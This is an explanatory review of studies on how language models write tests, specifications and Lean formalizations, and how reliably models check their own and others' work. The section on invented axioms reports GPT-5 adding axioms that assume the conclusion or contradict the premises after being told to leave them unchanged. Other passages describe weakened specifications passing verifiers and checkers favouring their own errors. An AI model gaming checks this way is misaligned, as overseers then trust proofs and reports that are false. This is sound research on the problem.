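The order in which a model writes the program and its tests makes a measurable difference. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write ten programs for each task in three collections of Python problems. From the programs that ran but gave wrong answers, they dropped any that failed more than half of the collection's own tests and, for each task, kept the one that failed the fewest. The faults are therefore real mistakes by language models, chosen for being hard to find.

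The models then wrote tests under several conditions. In one, a model saw only the task description, in a new conversation. In another, which imitates ordinary use of a coding assistant, the conversation already contained the faulty program as the model's own earlier answer. A test exposed a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. Tests written from the description alone exposed 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code.

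The gap remained with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning about what the program should do and which cases to test before it writes the tests. The table shows, in percentage points, how much larger a share of the faults each model exposed when it saw only the description.

| Model | Compared with description and program | Compared with program and chain of thought | Compared with tests later in the same conversation |
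|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 9.5 | 7.9 |

For four of the models, the first two columns differ by little more than a point, so reasoning recovered almost none of the loss. GPT-4.1 mini did worse with reasoning. Prompting the models to question and correct their first set of tests didn't help much either, although Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone.

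The most likely explanation is the one in the shipping example. Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test made the faulty and correct programs behave differently, whatever result the test expected. Tests written from the description alone were often the least likely to do this, yet they exposed the most faults. Neither the number of tests nor the share of lines they ran explained why they exposed more. Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that tests written with the program in view often reached the fault but expected the wrong answer, though they did not check the expected answers directly.

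Even the better order missed three quarters of the faults. The faults were chosen to be subtle, which lowers both figures, so the figures don't show how many bugs such tests would catch in everyday work. Starting a new conversation also doesn't help if the model misreads the sentence every time. The question of how often models repeat their own errors or share them with other models extends beyond test-writing.

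### How often a model's own tests are right

The 25% includes only tests that pass on a correct program. A developer without a correct program to compare with also has to deal with wrong tests. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from a request's specification, without showing them any program. They ran each suite on the developers' correct program and on wrong programs for the same request. The table gives percentages with 95% intervals.

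| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed wrong programs | Projects with a wrong program to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9 (47.9–63.7) | 13.0 (1.0–28.9) | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5 (28.7–42.5) | 68.5 (42.5–92.7) | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1 (23.4–37.0) | 50.8 (23.3–78.3) | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2 (35.0–49.6) | 83.5 (67.0–97.5) | 20 |

The false rejection rate, meaning the share of suites that failed the correct program, was between 44% and 70%, although part of it may come from suites that would not run, which made up between 11% and 24% of the total. The false acceptance rates are much less certain because they are based on so few projects. GLM-5.2's suites failed wrong programs more often than the correct one (84% against 58%). For Kimi K3 the two figures were nearly equal, and the other two models' suites failed the correct program more often than wrong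 ones. A developer would have learned nothing useful from a verdict by one of those suites, at least on these small samples.

These results look worse than those in *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), where six coding agents wrote complete test suites for 165 applications from detailed specifications. On average, 88% of the individual tests passed on the correct application. Most of the difference could come from counting suites instead of tests, since one wrong test makes a suite reject a correct program. If 88% of tests are right and errors are independent, a suite of ten tests is entirely right only 28% of the time. Egashira and colleagues had also repeatedly revised their specifications to remove ambiguities, which few software projects do.

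A false rejection does more harm when it comes with a wrong expected answer. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random and gave the model only a failure message, its revised program still worked in about 98% of cases. A wrong test gives the model a specific wrong result to aim for. Haeri and Ghelichi give the example of a function that formats durations, where a tester that expects "1h 0m 0s" pushes the code away from the right answer, "1h".

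### When the model also writes the specification

A verifier such as Dafny also covers inputs that nobody thought to test, but it doesn't correct a misreading shared by the code and the specification. If the specification wrongly requires free shipping for orders of $50 or more, a sound verifier will prove that the faulty function meets it for every possible order. Translating mathematics into Lean carries the same risk.

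A specification usually consists of an assumption about the inputs (the precondition) and a guarantee about the result (the postcondition). Either can be wrong. The next table shows how, using the correct reading of the shipping rule.

| Specification | Assumed order total | Guaranteed charge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | $0 or more | $0 above $50, otherwise $5 | Only correct programs verify |
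| Vacuous | above $50 and also below $50 | $0 above $50, otherwise $5 | Every program verifies, because no order meets the assumption |
| Too weak | $0 or more | $0 above $50 | A program that never charges for shipping verifies |
| Too strict about inputs | above $50 | $0 above $50, otherwise $5 | The same program verifies, because the proof ignores smaller orders |
| Too strict about results | $0 or more | as in the first row, but an error for a total of $0 | The correct program fails |

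The last fault makes the proof fail, so somebody may look into it. The other three make the proof easier, and the verifier reports success. If an assumption is too narrow to cover a $20 order, the verifier would reject other verified code that called the function with one, but unverified code can make the same call without being checked.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models write faulty specifications. Its 400 problems cover four programming languages, each with its own verifier. The model receives a request in English and writes a specification, then a program and the annotations that the verifier needs for a proof. It can't change the specification afterwards, which stops it from getting a failed proof accepted by deleting the guarantee it couldn't prove.

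For each problem, people had listed the obligations that a good specification should contain, and a solver checked the model's specification against the list. A guarantee earns credit if it logically implies the listed one. An assumption earns credit if the listed one implies it, so a specification that excludes legitimate inputs earns no credit for that item. This check also catches vacuous assumptions, but it misses unnecessary guarantees, because a specification that guarantees too much still implies every guarantee on the list.

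One of the models' specifications was too weak in the way the table describes. A Python function had to return one value if a flag was set and another if it was not. The specification covered only the first case, so a program that always returned the first value would have passed.

The next table adds up the published results for the four languages. Each figure is a number of problems out of 400, with one attempt per problem and no repair. In the last column, the model received a human-written specification and only had to produce the program and annotations.

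| Model | Verified against its own specification | Verified, and specification complete | Verified against a supplied specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 222 | 117 | 323 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 254 | 142 | 343 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 322 | 205 | 349 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 338 | 239 | 376 |

Across the four models, 38% of the verified programs had a specification that missed at least one obligation. Even the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5, had a figure of 29%. All the supplied specifications were complete, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns, where the models succeeded about twice as often with a supplied specification (87% against 44%).

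The solver probably undercounts good specifications. In one Rust problem, the function removes the last item from a list, and the model specified the result with a single equation between the new list and the old one without its last item. This earned credit for two obligations out of three. A second version, which stated the new length and the unchanged items separately, earned all three, although the equation seems to imply the same facts. The 38% is therefore better read as an upper estimate.

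Qian and colleagues also warn against treating the gap in results between self-written and supplied specifications as a measure of specification errors. Supplying a specification gives the model extra information about the task but also changes what it has to prove, and these effects can cancel out. On the Rust problems, Kimi-K2.7-Code verified 91 of 100 programs with either kind of specification. Switching to supplied specifications made four failing programs verify and four verifying programs fail. Only 57 of the 91 programs that verified against the model's own specifications had complete specifications. In two problems highlighted in another comparison, the supplied specification required proof that a multiplication could not overflow (exceed the largest number the variable can hold), a requirement the self-written one left out.

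When a model can't change its specification, repairing the program with a verifier's messages leaves any gaps in the specification unfixed. When Qian and colleagues had models repair programs this way, the number of verified programs rose from 1,136 to 1,284 out of 1,600, but the number that also had a complete specification rose by only 46, so more than two thirds of the gain came from programs proved against incomplete specifications. Better specifications can also be harder to satisfy. When the models first listed the requirements and then checked their specifications against the list, coverage of the obligations rose from 72% to 78%, but the share of programs that verified fell from 71.0% to 65.6%. Using both methods brought full success to 49.1% overall and 65.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.

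### Remedies that researchers have measured

The simplest remedy is to have the model write tests before the program, or at least in a conversation that doesn't contain it. Tests written without the program in view kept their advantage even when Konstantinou and colleagues made the task descriptions vaguer. On one of the three collections, tests written from the vaguer descriptions alone still exposed 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more of the faults than tests written with the original description and the program in view. So seeing the program misled the models more than a vague description did.

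Giving the tester a list of rules to test helped much more. Haeri and Ghelichi wrote 18 small Python tasks whose short descriptions leave out awkward cases, such as a range whose lower limit is above its upper limit. One model wrote each program from the description alone, and a second model then wrote the tests. In one version, the second model saw only the description and was told to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other, it also saw a list of rules and was told to write one test per rule. Both versions had the same number of tests, and Haeri and Ghelichi scored the repaired programs on a hidden, human-written test suite.

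With the rules, the final program was correct 38 percentage points more often. Tests written with the rules rejected no correct programs, while tests written without them rejected 33%. Haeri and Ghelichi then varied what the tester received, and the content of the rules mattered far more than their layout or step-by-step planning. Out of 30 faulty programs, tests based on the rules caught all 30, tests based on the same rules written as an ordinary paragraph caught 27, and tests planned step by step without the rules caught two.

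Haeri and Ghelichi wrote those rules and the code model had never seen them, so the test suite added information from outside the model. That makes the size of the gain less surprising. The gain did hold up on six further tasks whose rules came from published standards, where tests based on the rules caught every fault and the other tests caught 32%. The rules made no difference on eight tasks whose difficulty was in the algorithm. If a model wrote the rules too, the method would have the same weakness as self-written specifications.

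Mutation testing measures how well a test suite catches faults without waiting for real bugs. A tool or model makes many copies of a working program, called mutants, each with one deliberate fault. The score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. Egashira and colleagues built an average of 74 mutants per application, each breaking one requirement of the specification. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 55.5% of them and GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, while those of the other four agents each caught less than 40%. But the programs that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote from the same specifications passed about 92% of the reference tests.

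The test suites often missed mutants because they were too small and left out combinations of inputs, for example checking a command with one file path when the specification allowed several. Misunderstanding the specification was not the main cause, since scores stayed the same when the agents could also run a correct copy of the application while writing tests. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 31.3% of mutants at its lowest reasoning setting and 46.5% at a much higher one, so part of the weakness comes from low reasoning effort. A developer could also show the agent the mutants it missed and ask for more tests, but these scores don't measure how much that would help.

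Mutation testing also depends on starting from a correct program. In the shipping example, the mutant that replaces `>=` with `>` is the function the shop asked for. The test for the $50 order fails on it, so the suite gets credit for catching a fault even though the mutant is correct.

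## Faithfulness, or whether a formalization says what was meant

Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary language into a formal language, and a formalization is faithful if it means what its source meant. Language models now write theorems in Lean, a formal language, in large numbers. Lean can check that a statement is well formed and that a proof establishes it, but it can't check that the statement is faithful, because the original sentence is not part of its input. A shopkeeper could read a one-line specification for delivery charges and notice that it gets a $50 order wrong, but a Lean theorem is harder to read, because the reader has to know both the mathematics and the definitions in Lean's library.

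Most research on faithfulness concerns mathematics, where textbooks contain many precise sentences to translate. The same problem arises when a model writes a planning domain from an English description.

### One theorem and three wrong versions

An infinite series converges absolutely if its terms still have a finite total when we ignore their minus signs. A standard theorem states that rearranging the terms of such a series leaves its sum unchanged. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, print a Lean translation that all three of their human reviewers accepted. With different names for the variables, it reads:

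```lean
theorem rearrange (x : ℕ → ℝ)
    (h : Summable fun k => |x k|)
    (σ : Equiv.Perm ℕ) :
    ∑' k, x (σ k) = ∑' k, x k := by sorry
```

Here x is a sequence of real numbers, h is the hypothesis that its series converges absolutely, and σ is any rearrangement. The conclusion, on the last line, is that the two sums are equal. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, which lets Lean check that the statement is well formed before anyone proves it.

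Each change in the next table gives a statement that also compiles and is provable in Lean, but differs from the textbook theorem.

| Part changed | New Lean code | New meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | delete h | Any series keeps its sum when rearranged |
| Domain | add the condition that every term is at least 0 | A series without negative terms keeps its sum |
| Conclusion | `Summable fun k => x (σ k)` | The rearranged series converges, but perhaps to another sum |

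In ordinary mathematics, the theorem is false without its hypothesis. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges, but not absolutely, and reordering its terms can make it add up to any number. Lean still accepts a proof because Mathlib, its mathematics library, assigns the sum 0 to any series of real numbers that doesn't converge absolutely. For such a series, both sides of the equation are 0. The Lean theorem is true, but a reader who takes `∑'` for the ordinary infinite sum will believe a false one.

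The same convention misled people in the study. In another translation, the Lean code assumed that a series has a certain sum, which in Mathlib implies absolute convergence, although the textbook did not assume absolute convergence. Two of the three reviewers accepted the translation, as did both language models that graded it. A later check in Lean exposed the difference.

### How often valid Lean has the wrong meaning

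Zhang and colleagues tested translation into Lean on 227 statements from four open university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. They had no answer key, because the books contain no Lean code and a statement can have several faithful translations. They accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning it was well-formed Lean, and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. Their main system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, could get a draft from a specialised model, search Mathlib and the web, and submit its statement to Lean and read the error messages.

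The next table gives percentages of the statements. The last column shows how much of the gap consisted of real translation errors. People identified these errors for the agent, and newer language models identified them for the other systems.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Gap | Real errors in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 28.6 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8 | 19.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
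| Goedel-Prover | 20.7 | 6.2 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6 | 12.4 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2 | 57.7 | 29.5 | 23.8 |

With only one attempt, GPT-5.2 usually failed in a way that Lean could detect. The agent produced almost four times as many statements that compiled, but according to the judges, about a third of these had the wrong meaning. Many of the one-attempt systems' errors were crude, such as writing `True` in place of a condition.

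The agent's errors could be subtler. In one textbook exercise, a function g on a region of the complex plane has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero and turns every loop in the region into a loop that can shrink to a point without touching zero. The agent's version of the second condition leaves out what g does to the loop and requires only that, for every loop in the region, there exists some loop that can shrink to a point. A loop that never moves from its starting point always meets this requirement, so the condition is always true. Every function that is never zero would then have a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane without zero.

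Three blinded reviewers read all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but that the judges rejected. A majority confirmed 54 as errors, which is 23.8 of the 29.5 points, and considered the other 13 faithful. One expert read a random sample of 70 accepted translations and judged 67 of them faithful. The two audits imply that about 60 of the agent's 198 compiling translations were wrong, and that the judges' false acceptance and false rejection rates were both about 9%. The false acceptance rate is based on only three errors, so it could plausibly be as low as 4% or as high as 22%.

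GPT-5.2 both wrote and graded these translations. It accepted 134 of the agent's translations, while Gemini, the second judge, accepted 158. Requiring both to accept removed only three of GPT-5.2's 134. GPT-5.2 therefore caught roughly nine in ten of its own errors, whereas GPT-4 had accepted more than a third of its own wrong plans in Blocksworld. One likely reason is that the judge was given only the textbook statement and the finished Lean code, not the earlier attempts. Konstantinou and colleagues also found that models write better tests when they cannot see the program.

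One reason for caution is that Zhang and colleagues describe the other reviewers as blinded, but not the expert who read the accepted translations and had also collected the textbook statements. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026), covered 400 statements. There, the expert could see the judges' scores and marked down only 3 of 138 accepted translations. In a stricter audit of 59 outputs from Harmonic's system Aristotle, the three blinded reviewers confirmed 44 of 46 accepted outputs. That supports the judges in general, but it doesn't test GPT-5.2 on its own work. Using two models would also be little better than using one if both tend to miss the same errors.

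Any two reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75% of the 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected. In one dispute from the Aristotle audit, the textbook problem was to prove that a map between groups is a homomorphism, meaning that it respects multiplication, and that it never sends two different elements to the same element. The Lean version included only the second property, because Mathlib builds the first into the type of the map. Both judge models gave the translation a score of 10, but two of the three reviewers rejected it.

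### How feedback from Lean can change the meaning

Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with all eight combinations of its three tools. Averaged over the other tools, feedback from Lean raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points and the share that the judges accepted by 27.2. The remaining 22.1 points, or 45% of the gain in compilation, came from statements that compiled but that the judges rejected for having the wrong meaning. When feedback was the only tool, it raised the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127, but the number that compiled and failed on meaning also rose, from 9 to 76.

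This can happen even though every verdict from Lean is correct. When Lean reports an error, the model can remove it by finding the right way to express the troublesome phrase, or by simplifying or dropping the phrase. The agent's run ended as soon as the file passed a complete check in Lean. The prompt included an instruction to make sure the statement was faithful before finishing, but nothing enforced it. Lean accepts well-formed statements whether or not they are faithful, so as a test of meaning it had a false acceptance rate of 100% among them. As in any generate-and-test loop with a fallible checker, extra rounds then yield more accepted statements but not more reliable ones.

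The logarithm exercise shows why the wrong repair can be the easier one. To describe a loop in the plane without zero, the writer must give Lean a proof that the loop never passes through zero. The agent used loops in the whole plane, which need no such proof. Whether an error message led to this choice is a guess, but trying to clear an error would favor the option that needs less proof.

Some of these statements would probably have been wrong anyway, since the ones that need repair tend to be harder. The judges accepted 83% of results from runs of one or two steps and 12% from runs of 19 to 24 steps, and difficulty may account for much of that difference. But looking up definitions in Mathlib and on the web, in addition to reading Lean's errors, cut the number of compiling translations with the wrong meaning from 76 to 57, and slightly raised the number accepted. So at least some of the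 wrong translations came from not knowing the right term in the library. Verifier messages had a similar effect on the self-written program specifications that Qian and colleagues studied.

### When the judge is weaker than the translator

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same statements to two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt per statement and no tools. 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled, as did 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the statements for each model, four times the rate at which it accepted its own single attempts. It still rejected 54 compiling translations across the two models, which would suggest that they mistranslate more than a tenth of statements.

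Very few of the 54 rejections were justified. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, sorted them by cause, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed each decision. They attributed 32 to the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements (some were false as printed), 7 to both, and only 4 to translation errors. In the clearest translation error, Claude Opus 5.5's statement was supposed to count the different group structures on a set of n elements, but Lean filled in the set's usual multiplication, which made the statement false for n = 4.

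Claude Opus 5.5 was partly grading its own work here, so its review needs independent support. On translations with human labels, the same procedure found 47 of 57 errors. Stronger evidence comes from ten cases in which GPT-5.2 had accepted a translation from one of the two new models and rejected an almost identical one from the other. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine of these cases. In one pair, the two translations were identical, but GPT-5.2 had graded them 10 and 2.

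A judge's rejections mean less as the translator improves. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, m the judge's false acceptance rate and f its false rejection rate. The share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

If m and f are both 10%, then 79% of rejections are real errors when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are when 1% are wrong. The calculation mirrors the formula for accepted answers in a generate-and-test loop. Such a judge is useful when translations are poor, but a strong model that revises its work whenever the judge rejects it will mostly rewrite correct statements. GPT-5.2 accepted the same 8 of 16 wrongly rejected translations with or without the relevant Mathlib definitions.

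No one has reviewed the 189 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from each new model. They would contain very few errors if GPT-5.2 still caught nine in ten, but the errors a strong model makes may be exactly the ones an older judge misses.

### Invented axioms

The agent in *Beyond Compilation* only had to write a statement. A model that must also prove its statement could make the proof easier by choosing an easier statement. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. Each problem consists of premises in English and a conclusion to be judged true, false or uncertain. The model writes the premises as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and tries to prove the conclusion or its negation. It invents the vocabulary for each problem, so no library restricts what it can assume.

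Kim and colleagues count a formalization as gamed if its errors allow a proof that a faithful version would not, whatever the model was trying to do. They first had each model write the axioms, theorem and proof in one pass. In some runs, they told the model which answer to prove, even when it was wrong, and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. Across all the one-pass runs, 124 proofs compiled but gave a wrong definite answer, and a judge model considered the formalization faithful in 95 of them. The hint raised the unfaithful share from 16% to 35%, but those shares represent only 12 and 17 cases.

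Kim and colleagues then split the work into two steps. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then was given both and told to prove the theorem without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs, usually after a failed proof. Of the 105 additions that Kim and colleagues analysed, 59 assumed the conclusion and 12 contradicted the premises, which makes any statement provable in Lean. On the larger set of problems, GPT-5's definite answers were right 94% of the time in one pass and about 70% with the two-step procedure.

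A program can catch this behaviour by comparing the axioms before and after the proof. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered its axioms, but it mistranslated some premises in the first step, where there is nothing to compare them with. In one problem, a premise says that someone won at a place, and the conclusion is that they won at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 formalized the premise as a win at the event, which is the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 distinguished the place from the event, couldn't prove the theorem and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", so the invented axiom did not affect its answer.

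The finding that one-pass gaming is rare depends on how well gaming can be detected. Kim and colleagues looked for wrong answers, for problems where a model proved both an answer and its opposite, and for errors in a sample of the right answers. The judge model missed a case in which DeepSeek-R1 had turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores.

### Statements that depend on a whole book

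The meaning of a textbook statement often depends on something stated many pages earlier. Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook uses F for either the real or the complex numbers. In ProofNet, a widely used set of Lean translations, the translation of one exercise from the book covered only the complex numbers. Expert annotators later corrected it. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an error spreads to every later theorem that uses the faulty statement.

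One benchmark contains 460 Lean translations, 296 of them unfaithful, with the relevant passages of the source and the Lean definitions that each translation uses. Models had to match phrases of the text with pieces of the code and mark each match as faithful or not. GPT-6 Astra judged whether a translation was faithful overall with an average accuracy of 93.1% across faithful and unfaithful items, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful translations. When there were two or more defects, it found them all 4.5% of the time, which implies about 71% for translations with a single defect.

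On translations with exactly two defects, Astra found one and missed the other 68% of the time. If it had found each defect independently at the same rate, this would have happened 48% of the time. The model seems to look less hard for a second defect once it has a reason to reject the translation. This matters little if the goal is only to discard bad translations, but in a repair loop the model may fix the defect it found and later approve the translation with the other defect still in it. Feng and colleagues did not test such a loop.

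They also removed the surrounding text from some items, which left 85 of them without a definite answer. For example, it is impossible to tell from the exercise about V alone whether V is a space over the real or the complex numbers. Astra recognised such cases 28.2% of the time and otherwise settled on one reading. When the text spelled out each reading, Astra judged both correctly for 96.9% of these items. So it could apply a convention but usually didn't notice when one was missing. A model that writes a formal model from a short description also has to notice missing conventions.

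### Partial checks

In back-translation, a model turns the Lean statement into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the result with the source. People who build training data for formalizers use it to filter out bad statements. It should catch all three wrong versions of the rearrangement theorem, since each reads differently from the original in English. It can miss an error when a term's name suggests more or less than its definition. In one exercise in *Beyond Compilation*, the task is to prove that a group of matrices contains the identity matrix. The agent's version assumed a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity. A back-translation would very likely read "closed under products and inverses",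 as the textbook does.

A proof in Lean that two statements are equivalent doesn't depend on such readings, but it needs a trusted statement to compare with. Zhang and colleagues searched for proofs that 40 translations confirmed by the expert were equivalent to other accepted translations of the same exercises. They found proofs for 113 of 183 pairs, including all 46 that differed only trivially. The other 70 are unresolved, because a failed search does not show that two statements are not equivalent.

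Equivalence can also be too easy to prove. Any two proved theorems imply each other in the plain logical sense, so the rearrangement theorem is equivalent to all three of its wrong versions and to 1 + 1 = 2. The method therefore requires each proof to use the statement it starts from, which rules out the most trivial cases. The trusted statement may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that Lean showed at least three translations to be unfaithful after a majority of the reviewers had accepted them.

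Another check is to look for a contradiction among the hypotheses. If a prover can derive one, the statement is vacuous, like the shipping specification for orders both above and below $50. This would catch the 12 contradictory axioms that GPT-5 invented, but not the 59 cases in which it assumed the conclusion, unless the conclusion happened to conflict with a premise. It would also pass all three wrong versions of the rearrangement theorem, since their hypotheses are consistent. A faithful formalization can fail the check if the original problem contradicts itself, as Kim and colleagues found in the English premises of seven problems.

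*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks formalizations of problems with a single answer by putting different answers into the same Lean statement and trying to prove each. If two answers can be proved, the statement is wrong. In the paper's example, some children share 12 candies and each gets 4, so there are 3 children. The formalizer left out the 4 and required only that the number of children divide 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6. The check flagged 1.8% of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for competition problems, and at least 6.1% of those from smaller open models. These are lower limits on the error rate, because a wrong statement passes if it has only one provable answer. For example, if the formalizer had replaced the 4 with a 2, only 6 would be provable.

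All of these checks can reveal errors in a formalization, but none can prove it faithful. They fail in different ways, so running several should catch more errors than running one. A person who reads the statement can still make the mistakes that the reviewers made with Mathlib's infinite sums, but may also notice a missing convention or condition.

### OpenAI's mathematics release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, after giving it about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that many of the proofs have a Lean version. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results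 have one. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

Lean reliably catches a sign error in a proof, but it catches one in the statement of a theorem only if the error makes the theorem impossible to prove. Press accounts do not name anyone who compared the formal theorems with those in the manuscripts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians, which advised OpenAI on the release, has not endorsed the findings.

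More is known about a smaller release of ten results in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the same model found the arguments, helped people prepare the manuscripts and then formalized each argument in Lean. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the main files contain no gaps and use only Lean's three standard axioms. They come with a list of the twelve main theorems and their locations, so a mathematician checking the translation has twelve statements to read. Their listed review status is "agent-reviewed".

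Lean users have worried about faithfulness for years. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2022), they complained that researchers had claimed to solve olympiad problems when the formal versions were weaker than the originals. One user had at first thought the claims were about the original problems. On the public formalization leaderboard run by the Lean project, organisers review every new problem before adding it, and a program checks the solutions that people or models submit.

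OpenAI could do something similar with modest effort. If each of the 372 families has one main result, 42% of them would be about 156 Lean statements. Specialists could read those statements and the definitions they depend on in far less time than they would need to referee the proofs.

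## Errors that the author and the checker share

An agent's review of a theorem, like the reviews of OpenAI's August results, adds little if the agent tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the theorem. A model may approve its own wrong output because it lacks the knowledge to see the error, because it approves almost anything, or because it judges its own work more leniently than other work. A model that lacks the knowledge needs a more knowledgeable checker, while one that favours its own work might do better if it didn't know whose work it was checking.

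### How experiments separate the explanations

Experimenters can change who appears to have made an error, or have the model check other models' errors. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Why the model misses its own error | The same error, presented as someone else's | Errors by other models |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the knowledge | Still misses it | Catches those it knows enough to see |
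| It is lenient towards every output | Still misses it | Misses most of them |
| It is lenient towards its own output | Catches it | Catches most of them |

If a model misses an error in its own work but catches the same error when it appears to be someone else's, it had the knowledge to catch it, which suggests favouritism. Missing more of its own errors than of other models' errors is weaker evidence. A model's own errors are concentrated where its knowledge is wrong, whereas it may well know the right answer where another model made a mistake, so even an impartial checker would miss more of its own errors.

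### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether 14 open models that do not write long reasoning before answering could correct the same errors in their own replies and in a user's message. In the first condition, Tsui inserted a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, into the model's reply and let the model continue writing. In the second, the user's message contained the same wrong answer and the model wrote a new reply. The errors ranged from slips on trivial questions to real mistakes that language models had made in mathematics problems. A model succeeded if it ended with the right answer.

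Let E be the success rate when the error is in the user's message and I the rate when it is in the model's own reply. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − I/E.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% over the 14 models. At that average, a model that corrects 80% of errors in a user's message would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. The blind spot was also large in two commercial models, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

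Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word adds no information about the problem, so the models could already correct most of these errors but did not. Tsui attributes this to training. In four common collections of example conversations, more than half of the replies contain no word that signals a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", so a model trained on them gets few examples of answers that change course partway through. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

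Reasoning models have a small blind spot or none. It averaged about 1% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, compared with 49% for the model it started from. Adding "Wait" gave much of the same improvement without any training. It raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate on its own inserted errors from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model.

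In this experiment, nobody asked the models to check anything. A model can stop once its own reply ends with "The answer is 3", but it has to respond to a user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of whose turn in the conversation contains it. The blind spot is therefore a failure to correct errors without being asked, and "Wait" may work much like a request to review the answer.

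The inserted errors also differ from the ones models make on their own. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so for roughly nine in ten, changing the apparent author made no difference. This suggests that the models lacked the knowledge to spot the errors or were lenient whoever the author was. Presenting errors as the user's helps mostly with those a model could easily see, and models probably avoid making many of those in the first place.

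### The own-error effect in medical image questions

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the own-error effect, a checker's greater tendency to accept a wrong output that it produced itself. They had six open models answer questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged every wrong answer, including its own, in a new session with no sign of which model had written it, giving 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers.

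Some checkers accept more than others, and some models make errors that are harder to spot. Jin and colleagues adjusted for both, and for differences between questions, with a mixed-effects regression. After these adjustments, the odds of accepting an error (the probability of accepting it divided by the probability of rejecting it) were higher for all six models when the author and the checker were the same model, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

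An odds ratio is easier to interpret as a change in the false acceptance rate. If a checker accepts a share m of other models' errors and the odds ratio is R, it accepts a share

Rm / (1 − m + Rm)

of its own. For example, a checker that misses 20% of others' errors has odds of 0.25 of accepting one. Multiplying by 2.32 gives 0.58, which is a probability of 37%, and multiplying by 8.53 gives 2.13, a probability of 68%.

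| Misses of others' errors | Misses of its own, ratio 2.32 | Misses of its own, ratio 8.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 31% |
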